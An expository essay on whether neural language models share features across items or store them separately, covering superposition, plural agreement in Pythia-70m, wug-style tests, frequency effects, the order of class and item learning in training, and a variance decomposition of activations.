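# Whether neural language models share features across items or store each item separately

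## What sharing a feature and storing an item separately mean

A neural language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and in doing so it learns to handle a very large number of items correctly, including words, phrases, facts, sums and whole passages. It may use the same mechanism for many of these items, or it may handle each one separately. For example, a model that gives the right plural for a thousand English nouns could have one mechanism that in effect adds "s" to every noun, or it could have a thousand entries that each pair a noun with its plural, such as "dog" with "dogs". The two models would behave identically on those nouns. Both would need a separate entry for "child", because practice with regular nouns doesn't teach a model that the plural is "children".

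The two models would behave differently in other cases. The one with a general mechanism should handle a noun that was not in its training text, and damaging that mechanism would spoil all the regular plurals together. In the model with separate entries, damaging the entry for "dog" would not affect "table".

An *item* is one thing a language model has learned to handle, such as a word, a fact or a passage. A *component* is a part or property that several items have in common, such as an affix or a word class. A *shared feature* is something inside the model (a direction, a neuron or a set of weights) that the model uses for every item with a given component. *Item-specific storage* is information that the model uses for only one item. A *lookup table* is a mapping that one can describe only by listing each input with its output.

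### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as *tokens*, which are numbered chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-70m, a small open model built for research, has 50,304 of them. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how this model handles singular and plural. They point out that its tokens don't follow the structure of words. "Go" is token 564 and "goes" is token 4566. "Uphold" is a single token, while "upholds" splits into "up" and "holds". The singular and plural of a common noun, such as "dog" and "dogs", are two tokens with unrelated numbers, so the model can't form the plural by adding an s and has to learn from their use whatever they have in common. The example's thousand nouns are a realistic number, since Solinsky and Pakhomov collected 1,700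 nouns whose singular and plural are both single tokens.

The model first looks up each token in a table called the *embedding* matrix. The token's number selects a row that belongs only to that token, which in Pythia-70m is a list of 512 numbers. Sharing can begin at this step if the rows for different tokens, such as plural nouns, resemble one another in some systematic way.

From then on, the model keeps one running vector for each position in the text, called the *residual stream*. A transformer is a stack of *layers* (six in Pythia-70m), and each layer adds its results to this vector. Each layer has two parts, attention and an *MLP layer*. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. For example, after "The men in the park", the model has to predict "are" at the position of "park", so attention has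 to bring the plural over from "men". The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number in it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. The numbers in the wide vector are the *neurons*. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

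The matrices are the model's *weights*, which stay fixed once training ends. The vectors are its *activations*, which the model recomputes for each input. Researchers can change an activation during a run, which is called an *intervention*, or make a lasting change to the weights, which is called an *edit*.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defends the view that networks mostly represent features as directions in the space of activations. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and is present with strength x₁, and likewise for the others, then the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". On this view, the vector for "dogs" might contain one direction for dogs and another for plurality. A later layer could then detect the plural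 of any noun by taking the dot product with the plurality direction, which would be a feature shared across nouns.

A space of 512 dimensions can hold far more than 512 features. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, but the number that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In *superposition*, a model uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because activating one feature also registers as a slight activation of features with nearby directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing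 in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, activating one feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours, which is tolerable if neighbouring features are rarely needed at the same time.

A neuron is a single axis of the space, so if features lie along thousands of directions that don't line up with the axes, each neuron will respond to many features. This is the usual explanation for *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite one in an image classifier that responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the most natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If so, we would expect a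 model to represent plurality, which it needs constantly, along a fairly clean direction, and to superpose features specific to one uncommon noun with many others. This is a conjecture about large models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

### Microfeatures, macrofeatures and three kinds of task

Whether a model can share features across items depends partly on what it has to learn. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this argument in the fourth post of its "Fact Finding" series, after failing to fully explain how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The post distinguishes two kinds of feature. A *microfeature* describes an input in specific terms, such as "is Michael Jordan", so it is of little use for other inputs. A *macrofeature* describes an input in general terms, such as "is a plural noun", and may help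 with many inputs if it is relevant to the task.

If each point on a sheet is coloured red or blue at random, a learner has to memorise the colours point by point, and the only features that help are of the form "is point number 37". Google DeepMind calls this *pure memorisation*: having seen some examples gives no advantage on new ones beyond knowing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help a learner name Donovan Mitchell's team. If the colours instead form a checkerboard of nine patches, a learner can find the patches and colour a new point like its neighbours. This is *generalisation*, and "lies in patch 4" is a relevant macrofeature. English plurals fall in between, under *memorisation with rules of thumb*. "Add s" gets most nouns right, but perfect performance still requires memorising "children". Facts that come in correlated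 pairs also fall in between. If nearly all blue points are circles and nearly all red ones are crosses, storing colour and shape together takes less capacity than storing them separately, even though neither follows from any rule.

The post argues that pure memorisation involves no relevant macrofeature, so the intermediate states of a model that does the task cannot be interpreted in terms of one, and the only full account of how the model works is the list of inputs and outputs. The argument holds, but partly by definition. Many athletes share the macrofeature "plays basketball", which Google DeepMind excludes because it becomes available only *after* the lookup has succeeded.

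The post also points out that any neuron can be described as a lookup table over a finite set of inputs. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge "represents" three parts of one and one part of the other, and so on. The same kind of table can be written for a neuron that detects edges in photographs, so writing one does not show that the model stores its items separately. The test is whether a shorter description, in terms of macrofeatures, works as well.

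The presence of a macrofeature also doesn't show that the sharing matters. In the model that Google DeepMind studied, a feature for the first name "George" persisted to the output because the residual stream carries information forward unless something removes it. Many athletes share this feature, but it has almost nothing to do with which sports they play.

### Three senses of "sharing"

The claim that a model shares something across items can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

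Two items very likely use some of the same neurons, but this is little evidence that they share features. If a model represents thousands of features with the same neurons, items with nothing in common will activate overlapping sets of them. This happens even when the model memorises each item. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) found that toy networks that overfitted limited data stored individual data points in superposition, while those trained on more data stored features. Data points suit superposition well because two of them never occur together, so they cannot interfere. A model could therefore keep a separate entry for each of a thousand nouns and spread every entry over the same few hundred neurons.

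*Do the items share a meaningful feature?* Here one looks for a direction that is present for the items with the component and absent for the rest. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for such directions with *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the embedding of Pythia-70m they found eight plural features that affected the choice of verb. These were not eight copies of one thing. One was strongest on people ("men", "women", "teachers"), another mostly on concrete objects such as "balloons" and "lamps", a third on a curious mixture of art, learning and religion ("poems", "saints", "historians"). In two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, a single plural feature dominated, with a few weaker number features beside it. So the small model seems to share plurality within families of nouns, and the larger ones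 more broadly. I would not lean hard on the number eight, since

 
Solinsky and Pakhomov themselves suspect that their autoencoders split some features that ought to count as one.

*Does the model use the feature, and for all of the items?* A feature can be present without affecting the output. In Pythia-70m, some features that mark plural nouns have no effect on the verb when altered. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in the fifth layer that made the model strongly favour plural verbs when they forced it on. But when they left it alone, on sentences that begin like "The man that the dog sees", its value followed the number of "dog", although the verb still to come had to agree with "man". The model was therefore not relying on the feature for that agreement, even though the feature could change the verb. Showing that a model uses a feature requires showing both that the feature varies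 with the component when nobody intervenes and that changing the feature changes the output. The effect must also be tested on all of the items, because a feature that controls the verb after 600 plural nouns may do nothing after the other 400.

### Sharing as a matter of degree

Whether a model shares a feature across items or stores each item separately is usually a matter of degree. Let dᵢ be the difference between the model's activations for the plural and the singular of noun i. If the model has only one plural feature, dᵢ is the same vector for every noun. If it has an unrelated entry for each of a thousand nouns, the vectors dᵢ point in a thousand unrelated directions. In general, dᵢ = d + eᵢ, where d is the average difference and eᵢ is the remainder for noun i, so the question is how large d is relative to the remainders.

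Real models both share features and store items separately, in proportions that change from layer to layer. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the representations of words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, into a part for the word, a part for the word class, and a part for the particular combination (what is specific to "walk" as a verb, beyond "walk" and verbs in general). It does the same for nouns as subjects and as objects. In all six models examined, the combination part made up under 1 per cent of the total for the three parts at the embedding and between 5 and 24 per cent at the deepest layer. The class part also grew with depth. This makes sense, since "walk" enters as the same token in either use and the model can only tell which one it is from the context. Measuring a single layer could therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion about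 the model as a whole.

Facts may follow a different pattern, with item-specific storage in early layers and shared features in later ones. Linking an athlete's name to a sport is close to pure memorisation, but once the model has made that link, it can represent every basketball player with the same "plays basketball" feature, and later layers can treat them all alike.

The same item can also need its own entry in one respect and share a feature in another. "Children" has an irregular form, but for agreement it takes "are" like an ordinary plural. In Pythia-70m, it is among the nouns that most strongly activate the plural feature for people, along with "teachers" and "workers".

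### The older dispute over exemplars and rules

Linguists and psychologists had argued over much the same alternatives for decades. One view was that speakers apply rules. In 1958 Jean Berko showed that children could give the plural of "wug", a word they had never heard, which they could not have taken from a list of memorised plurals. In the strongest version of this view, as Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) describe it, rules form the core of linguistic knowledge, while memory and association handle irregular forms outside that core. *Exemplar* theories hold instead that people store the examples they encounter and treat a new case like the stored ones it most resembles. On this account, a robin seems more of a bird than a chicken does because it resembles more of the stored birds, and no abstract definition of "bird" is necessary. Some researchers in this tradition hold that speakers store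 even perfectly regular forms whole if they are frequent enough.

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) challenged this division between a rule for regular verbs and a list of exceptions. It described a small neural network in which one set of units coded the sounds of a verb's stem and another coded the sounds of its past tense. The network learned by adjusting the connections between them. It had no separate rule or list, because the same weights produced both regular and irregular forms. Critics replied that the model could not represent certain words and could learn rules that no human language has. They also cited experiments in which people added the regular ending to an odd invented verb such as "ploamph" as readily as to a familiar-sounding one such as "plip", whereas the network's use of regular endings depended heavily on how closely a new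 verb resembled those it had learned. This difference helps distinguish applying a rule from generalising by similarity.

The exceptions turned out to be less irregular than the division implied. Seidenberg and Plaut call the past tense "quasiregular", meaning that irregular forms depart from the main pattern to different degrees. "Kept" still ends in the sound of a regular past tense, "ran" keeps the consonants of "run", and "went" shares nothing with "go". A learner that had learned the general pattern well would need to store very little extra for "kept".

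Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), who also simulated learners that only memorise, take the lesson of 1986 further in *Exemplars in Disguise*. They doubt that the dichotomy is well defined for such networks. They argue that learning how "give" behaves already involves learning what it shares with "sell" and what sets both apart from "go", so the class is embedded in the item. This is a good objection to looking for two separate stores in a model. It applies less to the narrower question of which other items change when we alter a given part of the model, because that question has an answer however thoroughly the weights mix the two kinds of knowledge.

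### The order of a test

To test that narrower question, a researcher first chooses a set of items and a component. For plurals, the items might be several hundred nouns whose singular and plural forms are each a single token. The component would be plurality, and the researcher would look at the verb the model produces after the noun.

The next step is to state what each hypothesis predicts before looking at the results. Suppose a researcher estimates a plural direction from half of the nouns and removes it from the activations of the other half. If the model uses one shared feature at that *site* (the place in the network where the change is made), the verbs after the second half should become singular. If the model stores plurality separately for each noun, removing the direction should have little or no effect on those verbs. If it shares plurality within families of nouns, as Pythia-70m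 appears to, a direction estimated from nouns for people should work on other nouns for people and much less on nouns for objects, such as "lamps".

The researcher first measures which layers hold a common direction worth changing, and whether that direction varies with number when the model runs normally. The researcher then changes the direction and counts how many of the other items with the component have outputs that change as predicted. Their share is called *propagation*. A value near 100 per cent favours a shared feature, while a value near zero favours separate storage or a poorly chosen site. Much of the interest is in intermediate values.

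The last check is for *leakage*, the share of items without the component whose outputs change anyway. Singular nouns should keep their singular verbs, and outputs for sentences unrelated to number should stay the same. A crude enough intervention will change almost everything the model produces, so propagation will be high even if the intervention isn't specific to plurals. If outputs change for 90 per cent of the plural nouns and 85 per cent of the unrelated items, the researcher has damaged the model in general and learned almost nothing about plurals.

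## What a model's outputs can and cannot show

The easiest way to look for shared features is to study only the model's outputs. A researcher gives the model some text and reads the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. The text can contain invented items, or items that were common or rare in training, and the researcher can run it through copies of the model saved at different points in training. Such tests can rule out simple versions of item-by-item storage, but they are much worse at showing that many items share one feature.

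### Invented items

Researchers can also give Berko's "wug" test to a language model. They invent a noun, such as "wug", and check whether the model gives "wugs" a higher probability than a wrong plural.

A correct answer proves more when the item is less familiar to the model. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used 30 invented words, made by changing the first consonant of real words in each language. The invented words are pronounceable, but each is only one sound away from a word that probably appeared many times in the model's training data. A model could therefore answer correctly by treating the invented word as it treats the real one.

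A stricter test uses invented tokens instead of invented spellings. English uses "a" before consonant sounds and "an" before vowel sounds, and *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested this choice with artificial embeddings statistically close to those of real tokens. The experimenters put each embedding into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", which the model had to translate into English. They then varied how much of one direction, associated with a word's first sound, the embedding contained. Averaged over 500 artificial tokens, this strongly shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all three models tested. The models could not have memorised an article for these tokens because the tokens had never occurred in training.

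New combinations of familiar words are a weaker kind of novelty. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) tested how well the model BERT chose between singular and plural verbs. Its error rate was 5 per cent higher for subjects and verbs that had never occurred together in training than for pairs that had. In grammatical nonsense sentences, the difference was 2 per cent. These gaps are far smaller than a table of memorised pairs would produce, but a rule that ignored the particular words would produce no gap. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) found that when particular subjects predictably came with particular verbs, models learned those associations and generalised poorly to new pairs. A failure on new pairs may therefore reflect predictable pairings in the training text more than a general tendency to store items separately.

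A model that does well on held-out real words may still not treat invented words as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared models with 107 Spanish speakers, who had heard or read two forms of an invented verb and produced a third. The models learned the irregular pattern from real verbs, but none extended it to invented verbs as the speakers did.

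### Frequency

If one mechanism produces every regular plural, a particular noun's frequency in training should matter little. If each noun instead has its own entry, the entries for rare nouns should be less reliable. Researchers have therefore long taken frequency effects as a sign of item-specific storage.

The evidence for frequency effects is mixed. BERT made fewer agreement errors with frequent verbs and frequent subject–verb pairs. But *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) found no relation between a noun's frequency and how well models handled its grammar, over a ten-thousandfold range of frequencies. Some nouns were still consistently easier than others across tasks and models, so the lack of a frequency effect doesn't show that a model treats all items alike.

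The presence of one doesn't show separate storage either, because a learner that combines an item's own record with that of similar items will also be sensitive to frequency. Statisticians call this *adaptive partial pooling*. For an item that has occurred n times, the estimate is

w × (the item's own average) + (1 − w) × (the group's average), where w = n / (n + s²/t²).

Here s² is the variance among observations of the same item, and t² is the variance between the averages of different items. If s²/t² is 4, an item's own record gets a weight of 0.2 if the item has occurred once and 0.9 if it has occurred 36 times. The estimate for an item that has never occurred is the group's average.

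In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) tested whether GPT-2 combines evidence from a group of similar contexts with evidence from each individual context. The model learned an artificial language whose strings ended in A or B. The odds of A depended on the token just before it, which was always X or Y, and on the token before that, which was one of 110 new tokens. After one pass through the data, GPT-2 grouped contexts by their final token, treating all those ending in X alike and all those ending in Y alike. Its predictions were closest to the true probabilities around the eleventh pass, when it relied more on the group for rare contexts and more on each context's own data for frequent ones. By the twentieth pass, it distinguished the individual contexts. By the fortieth, the effect of frequency was no longer statistically significant, although the group still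 had some influence at the fiftieth.

A frequency effect shows that the model's past exposure to an item affects the output, but the item's group may also affect it. The size of the frequency effect depends on when in training it is measured.

### Which comes first in training

If a model stores examples first and finds patterns among them later, it should learn how to use verbs such as "give" and "sell" separately before it treats them as a class. A model that starts with general classes should show the class behavior first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, examined which comes first in GPT-2 small, using 450 copies of the model saved over 400,000 training steps.

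Jian and Manning compared verbs whose arguments follow the same preposition. A reader expects a recipient, such as "family" or "public", after "gave the money to the", and a place, such as "airport", after "went to the". The experiment included 35 verbs of the first class and 36 of the second, in natural sentences cut off just before the noun. Two further classes of 16 verbs took "with": reciprocal verbs such as "speak" and "meet", and verbs like "spray" and "load". Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-token probabilities over all the sentences containing each verb, which gave one distribution per verb.

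They measured the distance between two such distributions, P and Q, with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and log 2, or about 0.693, when they have no token in common. For example, if the distribution for one verb is split evenly between "family" and "public", and the distribution for another is split evenly between "public" and "airport", the divergence is about 0.347, half the maximum.

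*Class onset* is the point at which verbs become closer to their own class than to the other one. For each verb, Jian and Manning compared its distances to verbs in the two classes using a one-tailed Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the distances together to determine whether those in one set tend to be larger. A verb passes if its distances to the other class are significantly larger (p < 0.001). *Item onset* is the point at which the average distance between verbs of the same class starts to rise, which means that the model is learning how individual verbs differ from the rest of their class.

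For the verbs with "to", class onset came about 50 steps before item onset. For the verbs with "with", the two onsets came at the same time. Individual verbs never separated first. Jian and Manning concluded that abstraction drives learning in GPT-2. To check that the training text alone didn't produce this order, they built a learner that only counted the words occurring with each verb. It showed the opposite order, with individual verbs separating before the classes became distinct.

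### A memoriser that seems to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski replied by simulating learners that could not learn abstractions, because they estimated each verb's distribution from that verb's data alone. The simulation used two classes of 35 and 36 artificial verbs, and each verb had 50 preferred words from a vocabulary of 1,000. Some of these words were common to all the verbs, some were shared only within a class, and the rest were particular to one verb.

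Their simplest learner has no noise. It starts with equal probabilities for all words and moves smoothly towards the verb's true distribution P:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × P,

with α rising from near 0 to 1. In 85 per cent of 5,400 runs, class onset came before item onset. The reverse happened in 12 per cent, and in the remaining 3 per cent the simulation detected neither onset.

The two criteria explain this result. Class onset depends only on the order of the distances, while item onset requires the average distance to reach a fixed size, which Houghton and Kapatsinski set at 0.01 for three consecutive steps. While α is small, all the distances are tiny and grow roughly as α², so doubling α makes them about four times larger but hardly changes their order. If the true distributions of "give" and "sell" are closer than those of "give" and "go", the learner's estimates are too, almost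 from the start. Suppose the distances are about 0.0001 within a class and 0.0002 between classes. The rank test can already detect the classes. The learner's estimates also differ between verbs in the same class, but those distances must grow a hundredfold before they count as item learning.

Real learners receive one word at a time, and the first few may be unrepresentative. Houghton and Kapatsinski's *Dirichlet-multinomial* learner takes this into account. After n observations of a verb, it gives each word the probability

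(count + k) / (n + kV),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. In effect, the learner starts as though it had already observed every word k times. With k = 0.001 and 1,000 words, the first word it observes after a verb immediately gets about half of the probability. Two verbs with different first words are then about 0.34 apart, far over the threshold, whether or not they belong to the same class. With k = 1, the same two observations put them only about 0.0002 apart, and the learner has time to accumulate evidence of the words common to the class.

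The order of the onsets changed accordingly, as the results for 5,400 runs at each value of k show:

| k | Class first | Item first | Same time | Neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

Jian and Manning's counting learner also had a value of k, which they fixed at 0.5. It did not show the same order as GPT-2, but that rules out only the memoriser with this value of k. A less sensitive memoriser might have matched GPT-2.

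One weakness of the reply is that Houghton and Kapatsinski had to supply the numerical thresholds themselves, because Jian and Manning read the onsets off their graphs and gave none for this experiment. But they tried 25 combinations of thresholds on two representative cases, and the order never changed. Their verbs are also synthetic, so one can't say which value of k would correspond to GPT-2.

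The observation behind the original claim still holds. GPT-2's predictions for these verbs separated by class at least as early as they separated by verb, which would not happen in a memoriser that reacts strongly to each observation. Jian and Manning found the same pattern for transitive verbs and for relative clauses. They also found that relative clauses appeared in the predictions one class at a time, at around step 950 for the reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for verbs like "give", although they acknowledge that frequency could affect such timing. But this order doesn't show that GPT-2 formed an abstraction, because every verb in the test had occurred in training, so a learner that cannot generalise could produce the same order.

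GPT-2 differs from the simulated memorisers, which smooth each verb towards a uniform distribution. In Kapatsinski's experiment, GPT-2 drew on other contexts of the same group. Houghton and Kapatsinski cite that experiment as a reason to expect transformers to react weakly to single observations. They add that such pooling may follow from the geometry of the representations, without any separate representation of the class.

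### Strings the model has never seen

Testing on held-out combinations throughout training avoids part of this problem, since a pure memoriser has stored nothing about them. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) did this with small transformers and an artificial grammar in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. The grammar had 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every string contained one token from each of the categories A to E, in that order, with a token from the sixth category, U, at the beginning or the end. The models trained on 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE sequences.

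This design shows how well a model could do from the grammar alone. Wang and colleagues measured the information in a string as −log₂ of the probability the model gives it. A model that has learned nothing gives 60 tokens equal probability at each of six positions, so a string takes 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training set, needs one bit for the position of U and log₂ 10 bits for each of the six tokens, or 20.93 bits in all. Learning the grammar can therefore save at most 14.51 bits. If a model saves more than that on a training string, it must have learned something about that string.

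Early in training, the savings on familiar and held-out strings rose together towards 14.51 bits in all three models. The smallest model stayed close to that level. The two larger models then saved more on the familiar strings but got worse on the held-out ones. Late in training, the largest model gave nearly every familiar string in the sample a higher probability than nearly every held-out one.

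A second experiment used a grammar in which tokens of category M preceded those of category N, and tokens of P preceded those of Q. Wang and colleagues chose points along a line from the centre of the M embeddings to the centre of the P embeddings and inserted them into strings as artificial tokens. Early in training, the model learned to predict N tokens after points nearer the M end and Q tokens after points nearer the P end, with a smooth transition between them. On this account, a category is a region of the embedding space, including the parts that no token occupies. In the largest model, the regions appeared by step 300 and later disintegrated, until the model no longer predicted N tokens even after the centre of M, although it still did fairly well with real M tokens.

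Wang and colleagues conclude that models form categories from the outset and that memorisation takes over later. Some small models show the reverse on other tasks, with generalisation coming late. Because the test strings were held out of training, their result is better evidence of early generalisation than the order in which two behaviours first appear, but the grammar favours that outcome. Unlike "give" and "sell", the tokens in each category are interchangeable, so the only specifics to learn are which combinations occurred. The later memorisation also came after heavy repetition, since a million steps of 128 strings each amount to 128 passes through the training set.

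### Rules against analogy

A model that generalises from the outset may still not be using a rule. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model extends a pattern to new words by rule or by analogy with the words it has stored. They pointed out that regular patterns can't settle this, because both accounts predict the same answers, so they studied how English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" and "aggressiveness".

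Hofmann and colleagues gave GPT-J, an older open model whose training text is public, 50 invented adjectives of each kind, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". Neither the adjectives nor the nouns derived from them occurred in the training text. They then fitted two simpler models to the relevant words in that text. One infers rules, such as "-ity" after "-tive", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores every example and picks the ending whose examples are, in total, more similar to the new adjective. Each simpler model had two versions, one that counts every distinct word once (by *type*) and one that counts every occurrence (by *token*).

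The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the same ending as GPT-J:

| Adjective | Rules, by type | Rules, by token | Analogy, by type | Analogy, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The invented adjective "pepulative" illustrates the difference. The rule models predict "pepulativity". So does analogy by type, because most adjectives in "-lative" favour "-ity", by 88 words to 27. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so analogy by token predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

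Hofmann and colleagues take these results to refute the use of rules, but the comparison with invented adjectives supports a weaker conclusion. Analogy by token does best on both variable types, but for "-ive" its lead over rules by token is not statistically significant, and analogy by *type* does worst on both. Whether a model counts its examples by token or by type matters as much here as whether it uses rules.

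Their other argument is based on word frequency. For real adjectives, they compared GPT-J's preference for the attested noun over the unattested alternative when that noun was rare (at most 10 occurrences) and when it was common (more than 100). The preference was stronger for common nouns in all ten types of adjective tested, including the most regular. If GPT-J built "selfishness" by rule each time, its preference should not depend on how often the word has occurred, so this is good evidence against a pure rule, though not against a shared feature with some word-specific information added. The effect of frequency was larger for the more variable types, as partial pooling also predicts, because a learner should rely less on the group when its members differ.

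GPT-J matched the choices of 22 English speakers less closely than any of the four simpler models did. GPT-4 did worse still on adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous", agreeing with the speakers on only 44 and 40 per cent of them, respectively. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the mismatch to people generalising over distinct words, which gives a very common word no more weight than a rare one.

### What a correct answer on a new item establishes

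A correct answer on a new item rules out a lookup table with one entry per item. The model must be using something the new item shares with familiar ones, even if that is only a resemblance to a few of them.

Suppose a learner stores only "bug–bugs", "mug–mugs", "rug–rugs" and "child–children". It compares "wug" with each stored noun and adds up the similarities for each kind of plural. If "wug" has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the first three nouns and 0.1 to "child", the regular plural wins 2.4 to 0.1. The learner passes the test without any general representation of the plural. Without "bug", the regular plural would still win 1.6 to 0.1. Storing additional regular nouns would make the learner's answers more reliable and more rule-like.

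Output tests can make this explanation less plausible by using new items that don't closely resemble any stored item, or that resemble the exceptions. The artificial tokens in the test of "a" and "an" are stronger evidence against it, because the embeddings of two versions of a token differ along only one direction. If closeness along that direction decides the article, the direction is itself a shared feature, even if one describes the model as treating a token like the vowel-initial words closest to it. Establishing this required changing the embeddings as well as looking at outputs.

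## Measuring how much of a representation is shared

A learner that only memorises can make the same predictions as one that has formed a class, so some researchers study activations instead of outputs. One method is the split between word, word class and combination in Houghton and colleagues' *Everyone Was Right*. Another, *probe transfer*, trains a classifier to recognise a component in one setting and applies it in a different one. The results of both methods are easy to over-interpret.

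### Splitting an activation into three parts

The method needs words that occur in two classes, such as "walk" and "run", which can each be a noun or a verb. The researcher runs the model on many sentences containing each word and records the activation at the word. Averaging over the sentences where "walk" is a noun gives one vector, M[walk, noun]. Doing the same for every word i and class c fills a grid, and each entry in it is the sum of four vectors:

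M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here μ is the average of the whole grid. The item part α(i) is the average for word i across its classes, minus μ. The class part β(c) is the average for class c across all the words, minus μ. The *interaction* γ(i,c) is what remains for a particular combination of word and class after subtracting μ, α(i) and β(c).

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an invented example:

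| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (4, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 2) |
| run | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Average | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 1.5) |

The item part is (2, 0.5) for "walk" and (−2, −0.5) for "run". The class part is (0, −1.5) for nouns and (0, 1.5) for verbs. The sum of the overall average, the part for "walk" and the part for verbs is (4, 3.5), while the entry for "walk" as a verb is (4, 4). The interaction is the difference, (0, 0.5), and it also has length 0.5 in the other three cells.

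The size of a part is its squared length, summed over the cells. The squared lengths in each cell are 4.25 for the item, 2.25 for the class and 0.25 for the interaction, so the sums over four cells are 17, 9 and 1, or about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.04 of the total. Summing over cells, as Houghton and colleagues also do, counts each item vector once for every class and each class vector once for every word. If each vector counted only once, a study with 78 words and two classes would have only two class vectors against 78 item vectors, and the class part would look negligible however strong it was.

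With two classes, the split also gives the quantities in the earlier formula dᵢ = d + eᵢ. The step from noun to verb is (0, 4) for "walk" and (0, 2) for "run". The average step d is (0, 3), and the remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The class part holds half of the average step, and the interaction holds half of each remainder. The shared fraction of the step therefore does not depend on the item part. It equals the class share divided by the sum of the class and interaction shares, which is 9/10 here.

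Statisticians call this split a two-way analysis of variance. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, had already used it to separate the effect of a token's position from that of the surrounding text, and found that the two parts were nearly at right angles in GPT-2 and BERT. If the interaction is negligible, researchers can use the separate parts to predict any combination, even one they have never observed. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe such a case, where a model's activation approaches the sum of an overall average, a vector for the task and a vector for the current token.

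### Removing the noise

Each average comes from a limited number of sentences and still partly reflects their particular contexts. This is a serious problem for the interaction, which is a small remainder. For nouns used as subjects and objects in the smallest of the models that Houghton and colleagues trained on child-accessible text, the surrounding context accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation between tokens. Averaging over some 17 tokens reduces this to about 3.4 per cent, and with two classes, half of that, or 1.7 per cent, ends up in the interaction. The real interaction is only 1.9 per cent, so without correction it would look nearly twice as large as it is.

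The correction is to divide the sentences for each word and class into two halves, carry out the decomposition on each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. If the halves give γ + e₁ and γ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are errors, then

(γ + e₁) · (γ + e₂) = |γ|² + γ·e₁ + γ·e₂ + e₁·e₂

The errors come from different sentences, so the last three terms average to zero. Squaring the estimate from a single half would instead add |e₁|², which is never negative.

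Suppose a word has no interaction, but chance gives (0.3, 0.1) in one half and (−0.1, 0.3) in the other. Each vector has a squared length of 0.1, so either half alone would suggest an interaction. Their dot product is −0.03 + 0.03 = 0. The cancellation is rarely this exact for one word, but it improves with more words.

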